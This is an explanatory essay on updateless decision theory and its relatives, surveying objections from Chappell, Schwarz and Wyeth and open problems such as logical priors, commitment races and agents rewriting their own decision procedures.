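Philosophers have an older version of the complaint, which doesn't depend on any confusion about evidence. It may be good to be the kind of agent that pays, and still irrational to pay. Richard Chappell (2010) raised this objection on LessWrong in August, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, three months before cousin_it's post. He drew on Derek Parfit's criticism of the philosopher David Gauthier, who had linked the rationality of an act to the value of the disposition behind it. As Parfit (2001) describes Gauthier's early view, it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. Parfit denied this, holding that it can be rational to give yourself a disposition and irrational to do what it then leads you to do.

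In Chappell's story, Tom is visibly someone who carries out his threats, however much this harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and afterwards takes a pill that makes him, just as visibly, someone who ignores threats. Tom sees this and leaves him alone, until a mental glitch makes Tom threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat and both die. Chappell says that taking the pill was sensible but ignoring the final threat was disastrously foolish.

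Chappell also imagined a demon that tortures anyone who is too rational. One commenter replied that TDT and UDT are meant for worlds where outcomes depend on what you would do, regardless of the reasoning that leads you to do it. The demon punishes a way of thinking, so no choice of action can help. This reply addresses the demon case but not the case of Tom, because Tom responds to exactly what Joe would do.

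UDT's recommendation to Joe depends on how likely the glitch looked beforehand. Say Joe values his life at $10 million and would pay $1,000 to be free of Tom's demands for good. If ignoring threats frees him except when Tom glitches, then ignoring them is the better policy as long as the chance of a glitch is below one in 10,000. UDT then recommends that Joe ignore the threat even with the bomb in front of him. Chappell and UDT's defenders agree about everything that will happen, but disagree about whether Joe's last act was rational.

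The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same complaint about functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of UDT, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed FDT, in which an agent compares what would happen if the theory itself recommended one act or another. Schwarz, who had refereed their paper for a journal, gives the example of a blackmailer who can ruin you but will go away for good if you pay $1. Blackmailers are extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because agents who refuse seldom attract blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" because the threat has already come and you can no longer choose to avoid it.

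UDT gives the same advice, but only under extreme assumptions. Suppose blackmailers demand $1, ruin would cost you $1 million, and blackmailers approach everyone who would pay. Refusing is the better policy only if they approach fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If they make more mistakes than that, UDT also tells you to hand over the dollar. Schwarz's example stipulates a predictor accurate enough to make refusing the better policy. That makes it a fair test of the principle, but little help in estimating how often UDT would ruin anyone.

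Defenders of these theories often say that agents who follow them do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on which outcomes one compares. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do far better, but those who refuse may do better over a whole life because fewer blackmailers approach them. Even this depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish followers of FDT. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict on the $1 case from neutral premises.

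Schwarz would make the agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants instead of its decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so blackmailers have no reason to approach it. This works in his example, but a proud agent also refuses a blackmailer who threatens everybody regardless of how they will respond. Refusing deters nothing in that case, and a UDT agent would pay.

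### Keeping faith with a past self

The usual reply to Chappell and Schwarz appeals to consistency over time. In counterfactual mugging, an updating agent prefers a plan of paying on tails before the toss, but prefers to refuse after learning that the coin landed tails. A UDT agent's preference doesn't change. It considered the possibility of tails when it chose its plan, so learning that the coin landed tails doesn't reveal anything it had failed to consider.

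It is hard to prove that agents would want to keep such a theory. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Abram Demski knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent able to rewrite itself would keep using UDT. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT, under particular conditions.

Chappell already accepts that the disposition is worth having, so even a complete proof wouldn't answer the objection. Consistency gives you a reason to choose a plan you can stick to, but it gives you a reason to perform the costly act only if you think a rational agent must act on the plan it would have chosen, which Chappell denies.

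In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes keeping the ordinary meaning of decision theory, on which paying Omega after tails is irrational, and adding a separate study of what we should commit our future selves to doing. He invites the reader to make one "great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it pays Omega out of loyalty to a past self, much as a person might get up early because they resolved to the night before.

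Schmied tests this on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover your home in glitter, and the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing it, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries almost no risk, since the box will almost certainly be empty. Under FDT, you should therefore take the left-hand box even when you can see the bomb. Schmied describes a person who does so in terror, unable to betray the earlier self who made the commitment. Schmied considers it an empirical question whether anyone could keep a commitment that far.

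The proposal makes the behaviour easier to understand, and Chappell could accept most of it. But it gives up the claim that paying is *rational*, which made UDT a rival to other decision theories. One reader compared the position to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism, where the best rule can require an act that isn't the best act. Schmied disagreed, and said that UDT's defenders are right to call the act itself correct but explain their reasons badly. Commitment theory is a way to make their advice palatable, but it isn't the account Schmied prefers. It also doesn't cover someone who first thinks about these matters when Omega is already asking for $100. That person has made no commitment to honour, but under UDT they should still pay.

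### When the prior is wrong

All these replies take for granted the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects that the prior may be mistaken. An agent bound to the commitments it would have made at the start could then repeat the same mistake forever. The theory's supporters also disagree about how far back the start is. The strongest view Wyeth found among them places it before the agent existed, when the agent could have known only what pure reason can establish about the universe.

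Counterfactual mugging shows how much depends on the prior. If the prior gives heads probability q, paying is worth

10,000q − 100(1 − q) = 10,100q − 100

This is positive when q exceeds 100/10,100, or about 1%. An agent with a prior of 50% pays, but if a sensible prior would have been 0.5%, the policy of paying loses $49.50 on average.

Wyeth's objection doesn't mean that a UDT agent can't learn about coins. Suppose Omega plays every week with a new toss of the same coin, and predicts what you would do given the record so far. Your prior gives equal weight to a fair coin and a coin with two tails. After n tosses, all tails, the fair-coin universes that match the record have 1/2ⁿ times the weight of the two-tailed universe. Paying is worth $4,950 on average in the former and loses $100 in the latter, so the best policy pays when

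4,950/2ⁿ > 100

This holds for n up to 5, so the agent pays the first six times Omega asks, then refuses unless a toss has come up heads. It chose this policy before the first toss, and in following it, the agent uses the record just as a learner would.

An updateless agent can stop paying after a long run of tails because its prior allowed for a coin with two tails. If the prior gave that coin zero probability, the best policy would be to keep paying forever, even after a thousand tails in a row. An ordinary Bayesian with the same prior couldn't learn that the coin had two tails either.

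UDT also has a problem that ordinary Bayesians don't. Demski imagines a prior that gives some weight to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward the kind of agent that updates. If that weight is 1% and the lizards pay $1 million to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth, refusing has an expected value of $10,000 and paying has one of about $4,900. A UDT agent therefore refuses Omega on Earth, no matter how clear it becomes that there are no lizards there.

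One reader asked why this problem was specific to UDT, since a Bayesian might also avoid apples all its life because its prior favours a god who rewards abstainers after death. Demski answered that evidence can lower the probability a Bayesian gives to such a god, whereas UDT uses only the original weight. The error persists whenever an act on Earth affects the payoff in the imaginary world. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior is likely to contain many such imaginary worlds.

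Some researchers therefore want to let the prior change a little. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), have agents revise it when they become aware of a possibility they had never conceived of, and then reconsider their plans. Demski considers requiring agents to update on every fact eventually, or having possible worlds bargain with each other. In his toy example of bargaining, you have $500 and Omega asks you for money five times over a single coin toss. If you maximise the product of your final wealth on heads and on tails, you pay twice and then stop. Any such change gives up some of the consistency that was UDT's main defence, because an agent that expects to update later may want to commit itself to not updating.

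Wyeth suggests choosing policies based on what one knows now. An agent that did this would keep the benefits of commitment in situations it had foreseen, without deferring to an earlier self that knew less. But Wyeth concedes that the agent would still have much of the problem if it could rewrite itself when it was first created and knew almost nothing. He is more troubled by versions of UDT that also hold an agent to its early beliefs about mathematics, because the agent might follow a bad policy forever due to a mistake it had long since corrected.

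## Logical uncertainty and the problems left open

UDT's defenders knew early on that mathematics would cause trouble. In the comments on the 2010 post, a reader called ata, who had been working towards a similar theory alone, asked which problems in decision theory remained. cousin_it listed five:

1. In a population of TDT agents, a single unidentified CDT agent does better than the others.
2. An agent with far more computing power than its predictor does worse because of it.
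3. A human can get more than a superintelligence in a simple bargaining game.
4. An agent can't always calculate the exact utility of an act, even when that act is plainly the best.
5. Nobody has a general theory of games between agents that know each other's source code and want different things.

Nesov replied that the first problem was already resolved, that the next two weren't real difficulties, and that the last two needed a better understanding of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you haven't yet worked out. Thirteen years later, Dai replied in the same thread. Dai wasn't sure about the problem of exact utilities, but thought the other four were definitely still open.

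cousin_it's example of the problem of exact utilities has two acts. Act A pays $5 and act B pays $10. Either way you get another $1 if anyone ever proves that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent. B is obviously better. But an agent that reasons from those axioms can't prove that they are consistent, so if it acts only on proofs of exact payoffs, it has no proof to act on. Nesov suggested comparing ranges instead, since A pays $5 or $6 and B pays $10 or $11.

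Another reader then gave an example in which the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. Suppose A pays $5, plus $6 if someone proves that P ≠ NP, and B pays $10, plus $5 if someone proves that P = NP. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) If you rule out a proof that P = NP, A is better only when the chance of a proof that P ≠ NP exceeds 5/6. To choose, the agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims, and Dai left those to the mathematical intuition.

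### When the agent can outthink the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if Omega predicted you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the boxes. A UDT agent treats the prediction as logically tied to its choice, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1 million.

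Now give the agent enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full, and make the predictor too weak to simulate the agent. This is the problem known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor can still reason about the agent in general terms:

1. The agent follows UDT1.1 and can simulate me.
2. It will run the simulation and find out what I predicted.
3. It will then treat my prediction as a settled fact. Whatever I predicted, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.
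4. It will therefore take both, so I should leave the opaque box empty.

The prediction is correct. The agent runs the simulation, learns that the opaque box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have received $1 million.

UDT1.1 puts its observations aside before it compares policies, but the mathematical intuition does its calculations during the comparison. Once it has worked out the predictor's output, it gives zero probability to every way the world program could run with a full box. In McAllister's notation, M(f, E) is zero for each such run E and every policy f. Taking one box then scores nothing, and taking both scores $1,000.

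ata asked whether the agent could simply choose not to predict Omega. cousin_it replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that handles this case automatically, and that existing formal versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'".

Nesov answered that the predictor's output doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the predictor is in effect a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and the agent can't do better than $1,000. Another agent might face a rock with "one box" written on it, but that would be a different decision problem, and the first agent can learn nothing from the comparison.

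Gary Drescher, who had posed a version of the problem, agreed that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision as UDT defines dependence. But he thought the real question was whether that definition is correct, and applying the definition isn't enough to settle that. Nesov replied that the arguments for the definition might still prove strong enough to settle this case too.

Dai later answered that the predictor isn't a rock, because it reaches its output by reasoning about the agent. One premise of that reasoning is that "UDT1.1 is not updateless with regard to logical facts". This description of the predictor seems better than calling it a rock, since the same reasoning about a different kind of agent could have led to a full box. But it leaves open how to build an agent for which that premise is false.

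The bargaining game on cousin_it's list has the same structure. Two players each write down a sum. If the sums total $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. A human playing against a superintelligence can instead demand $9. The superintelligence predicts this, treats it as a fact, and asks for $1, its best reply. Nesov again called the weaker player a rock, this time marked "$9". Dai again answered that the human chose $9 by reasoning about how the opponent would respond.

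A superintelligence could avoid this by demanding $5 whatever it predicts. A human who understood that would also ask for $5. But the human could be just as stubborn about $9, and then both would get nothing. Each player has a reason to commit before thinking about what the other will do, and Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists such "commitment races" among the unsolved problems. The race extends to what Dai calls logical time, the order in which agents work things out rather than the order in which they act. Telling agents to ignore the results of their own calculations therefore doesn't settle who gets the larger share.

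### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes an agent with a reason to ignore its own calculations. You are a machine that wants only paperclips. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has therefore given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given a staple-loving machine a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple-loving machine now asks you to hand over your universe. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted both of you to agree to such a swap, because it offered an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

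cousin_it turned this into a version of counterfactual mugging in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). The rules are the same, except that an even millionth digit of pi counts as tails and an odd one as heads. By the time Omega asks, you can calculate the digit yourself.

To work out whether you should pay, cousin_it imagines an AI that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a program, P, to face Omega in its place. P will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds, this bet is as good as the one on the coin, so the AI writes a P that pays.

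But when P faces Omega, the fact that the digit is even may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If P followed UDT1.1, it would calculate the digit, give no weight to the case where it is odd, and refuse. So an AI that follows UDT1.1 would want its successor to follow some other theory. UDT was supposed to make this kind of precommitment unnecessary.

A logically updateless agent would pay. cousin_it suggested that such an agent would need a "logical prior", a set of weights for mathematical statements that its designer fixes at the start. The agent would keep using these weights however much mathematics it learned. If the prior gave some weight to 2 + 2 = 5, the agent might have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where that is true. cousin_it found this conclusion startling but saw no clear way to avoid it.

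It is also hard to say what a logical prior would contain. The axioms of arithmetic determine every digit of pi, so under ordinary probability theory, anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the millionth digit. One commenter thought that 50% was still a good probability for someone who hadn't done the calculation. People do treat such questions this way, but doing so requires rules other than those of ordinary probability theory.

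Omega's task is also unclear. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega must then work out what you would have done after checking the digit and finding it even, but a correct check can't give that result. cousin_it welcomed the idea of comparing proof lengths. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", Omega should count you as someone who pays. Another commenter objected that some digits might have very short proofs of their own. An agent might then be unable to arrange a shorter proof that it pays, and it isn't clear why the agent should lose money for that.

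cousin_it and Paul Christiano worked on the problem in 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from the view that an agent too weak to calculate the digit should agree to pay. Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) gives the name of the resulting algorithm as UDT 1.5, and proposes a different prior for it that should make an agent more willing to endorse improvements to its own beliefs.

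Descriptions of UDT sometimes confuse these versions. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth writes that UDT "as introduced by Wei Dai" also holds an agent to its earlier beliefs about logic. This doesn't match Dai's statement about UDT1.1, or the way UDT1 and UDT1.1 use the mathematical intuition. The description fits the logically updateless versions that people tried to build later, including UDT2, a loosely specified variant from discussion of Dai's paperclip problem. Wyeth's worry about old mathematical mistakes therefore applies to those later versions. UDT1.1 has the opposite fault, since it acts on every calculation it completes, even when it would have done better to ignore the result.

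### One CDT agent among many TDT agents

The mixed population raises a doubt about whether an agent should want to follow UDT or TDT at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose 99 TDT agents and one CDT agent are paired at random for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Everyone knows that there is one CDT agent, but nobody can tell which it is. A TDT agent treats its choice as settling what the other TDT agents do. Its partner is another TDT agent with probability 98/99, so cooperating has an expected value of 3 × 98/99, or about 2.97, whereas each TDT agent would get 1 if they all defected. The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent defects and gets 5.

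The advantage persists as CDT agents become more common. If k of the 100 agents are TDT agents, cooperating gives each of them an average of 3(k − 1)/99, which is more than 1 when k is at least 35. With exactly 35, a TDT agent averages about 1.03 and a CDT agent about 2.41. If agents with higher scores left more descendants, the CDT agents would spread until the TDT agents stopped cooperating.

Dai imagines that a random mutation produced the CDT agent. It would get 3 instead of 5 if it became a TDT agent, so it has good reason not to become one or hand its decisions to one. Dai asks how we know that *we* aren't in the CDT agent's position, though he doesn't conclude that UDT is wrong. The example weakens an argument for UDT that doesn't depend on intuitions about Omega, namely that agents with other theories would choose to adopt it.

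One reader didn't think this was a serious problem. The reader argued that it is always an advantage if others think your choice is correlated with theirs when you know it isn't, just as it is an advantage to be the only person who can get away with cheating. Dai answered that the CDT agent tricks nobody, because the others know it is there and assign the right probability to meeting it.

cousin_it suggested that the result is about the size of groups. Put two groups in the tournament, each able to agree on a strategy that maximises its own average score. If one is much smaller, it can defect while the larger one cooperates, and it will score higher. Members of the large group do worse because they care about more people, and not because their decision theory is bad. Dai objected that the decision theories do seem to matter, because a lone TDT agent among CDT agents gains nothing. cousin_it's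 two groups avoid that asymmetry, but Dai doubted that TDT agents really care about each other, since one would exploit another if it could do so without consequences. cousin_it admitted that it was hard to state formally how caring about others differs from cooperating with them because of a good decision theory.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, argued that no decision theory can do best in every game. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. A driver following any sensible theory swerves against a "rock", a driver that always goes straight. But two followers of the same ideal theory would have to share the risk or the advantage equally, so the rock does better against the theory than the theory does against itself. Dai replied that nobody is tempted to adopt a rock as a decision theory. The puzzle is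 that a CDT agent, which can reason about the choice, has reason to stay one.

Kosoy then sketched agents that haggle. Each starts by demanding the best payoff it could get and gradually lowers its demands until some group can guarantee its members what they are asking for. Three identical hagglers playing a version of the mixed game all cooperate, but if one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it may defect while they cooperate. A CDT agent could therefore turn itself into a slow haggler and be no worse off. The theory was unpublished, and Kosoy corrected some of her own earlier claims while explaining it.

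Dai thought the account plausible if the mathematics worked out, but he wanted to know how an agent should choose its prior, which affects how fast the agent lowers its demands. Kosoy thinks this choice is subjective and that no prior is best in every universe. Dai had already said he would find such an answer unsatisfying.

### Dai's assessment in 2023

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai regretted that MIRI had presented its related theory, FDT, as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have been more interested to hear that this line of thought had turned one major open problem into many. He then conceded that this criticism was probably unfair to MIRI, since he didn't remember objecting when it sent him drafts. In the early days, UDT had seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

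Dai lists seven open problems. Three are commitment races, the mixed population and the general difficulty of game theory between UDT agents. A fourth is selfish values, which UDT's definition of utility leaves out. UDT also turns questions about which copy of yourself you are into questions about what you care about, without explaining where those preferences should come from. UDT agents can inspect their own source code to see whose decisions are correlated with theirs, but humans can't. Finally, there is no agreed account of what "if I did this, that would follow" means when the agent is a program whose output is already determined.

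Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and had mostly stopped working on decision theory. Kosoy thought this was too pessimistic. She accepted that the problems were open and that none of the old formal versions was correct, but thought later progress in the theory of learning agents supported the intuition behind UDT.

### Attempts since then

The 2024 post sequence *UDT1.01* is an attempt to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. The first difficulty is the number of policies. Suppose an agent makes one of two possible observations at each step, chooses between two acts, and plays for ten steps. It can face 1,023 different situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. The agent also can't learn which policy is best by trial and error in every environment, because some environments reward one exact policy and punish all others.

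The sequence therefore assumes that most such environments don't occur. Its agent improves its acts one at a time, as UDT1 does, until no single change would help. This makes the search much easier, but it sets aside coordination between different situations, which was Dai's reason for moving to UDT1.1. An agent in the two-copies game could again get stuck with a policy that only a joint change would improve.

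Demski's open-minded version of UDT, also from 2024, is meant for agents that start with poor beliefs. Demski imagines Omega returning every week to ask for $100 because of the *same* digit of pi. An agent that never updates on the digit pays forever. Under one rule Demski considers, the agent acts on what it knew at an earlier time, and that time must keep moving forward. For example, in week t it might act on what it knew in week t/2. If it calculates the digit in week 20, it pays through week 39 and stops in week 40.

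The rule assumes that the agent's later beliefs deserve more trust than its first ones. It shows that an agent can get some of the benefits of commitment and still learn eventually, but the agent still has a reason to rewrite itself before it stops paying. Demski offers the rule as an illustration, not a requirement of rationality.

Demski and colleagues ask when a UDT agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. For UDT1.1, they assume that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, so nobody rewards or punishes it for how it thinks. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and has the same expected utility, so a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self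 to think for it.

UDT1 does leave decisions to later selves, but the proof for it needs more assumptions. The simplest is that the agent never faces a coordination problem like the two-copies game. A more elaborate proof doesn't require the agent to know which acts it will choose later, but does require it to know how good they will be. This is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

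None of these proofs covers the AI that had to write P, because they assume the agent's probabilities don't change as it calculates. Demski and colleagues use another variant of counterfactual mugging to suggest how such an AI should behave. The coin has an unknown bias, and you see some practice tosses first. If Omega bases its prediction on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless heads looks very unlikely. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of what you saw. An agent following UDT1.1 thus uses the evidence only when Omega does, and Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way.

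They build on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, so a plan that looked best at the start may be worthless. It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They replace observations with the agent's complete state of belief, but a description of that state is much longer than any statement the agent has yet assigned a probability to. They outline a way around this and conjecture that, with further conditions, an agent using a version of UDT1 could handle logical uncertainty without wanting to rewrite itself.
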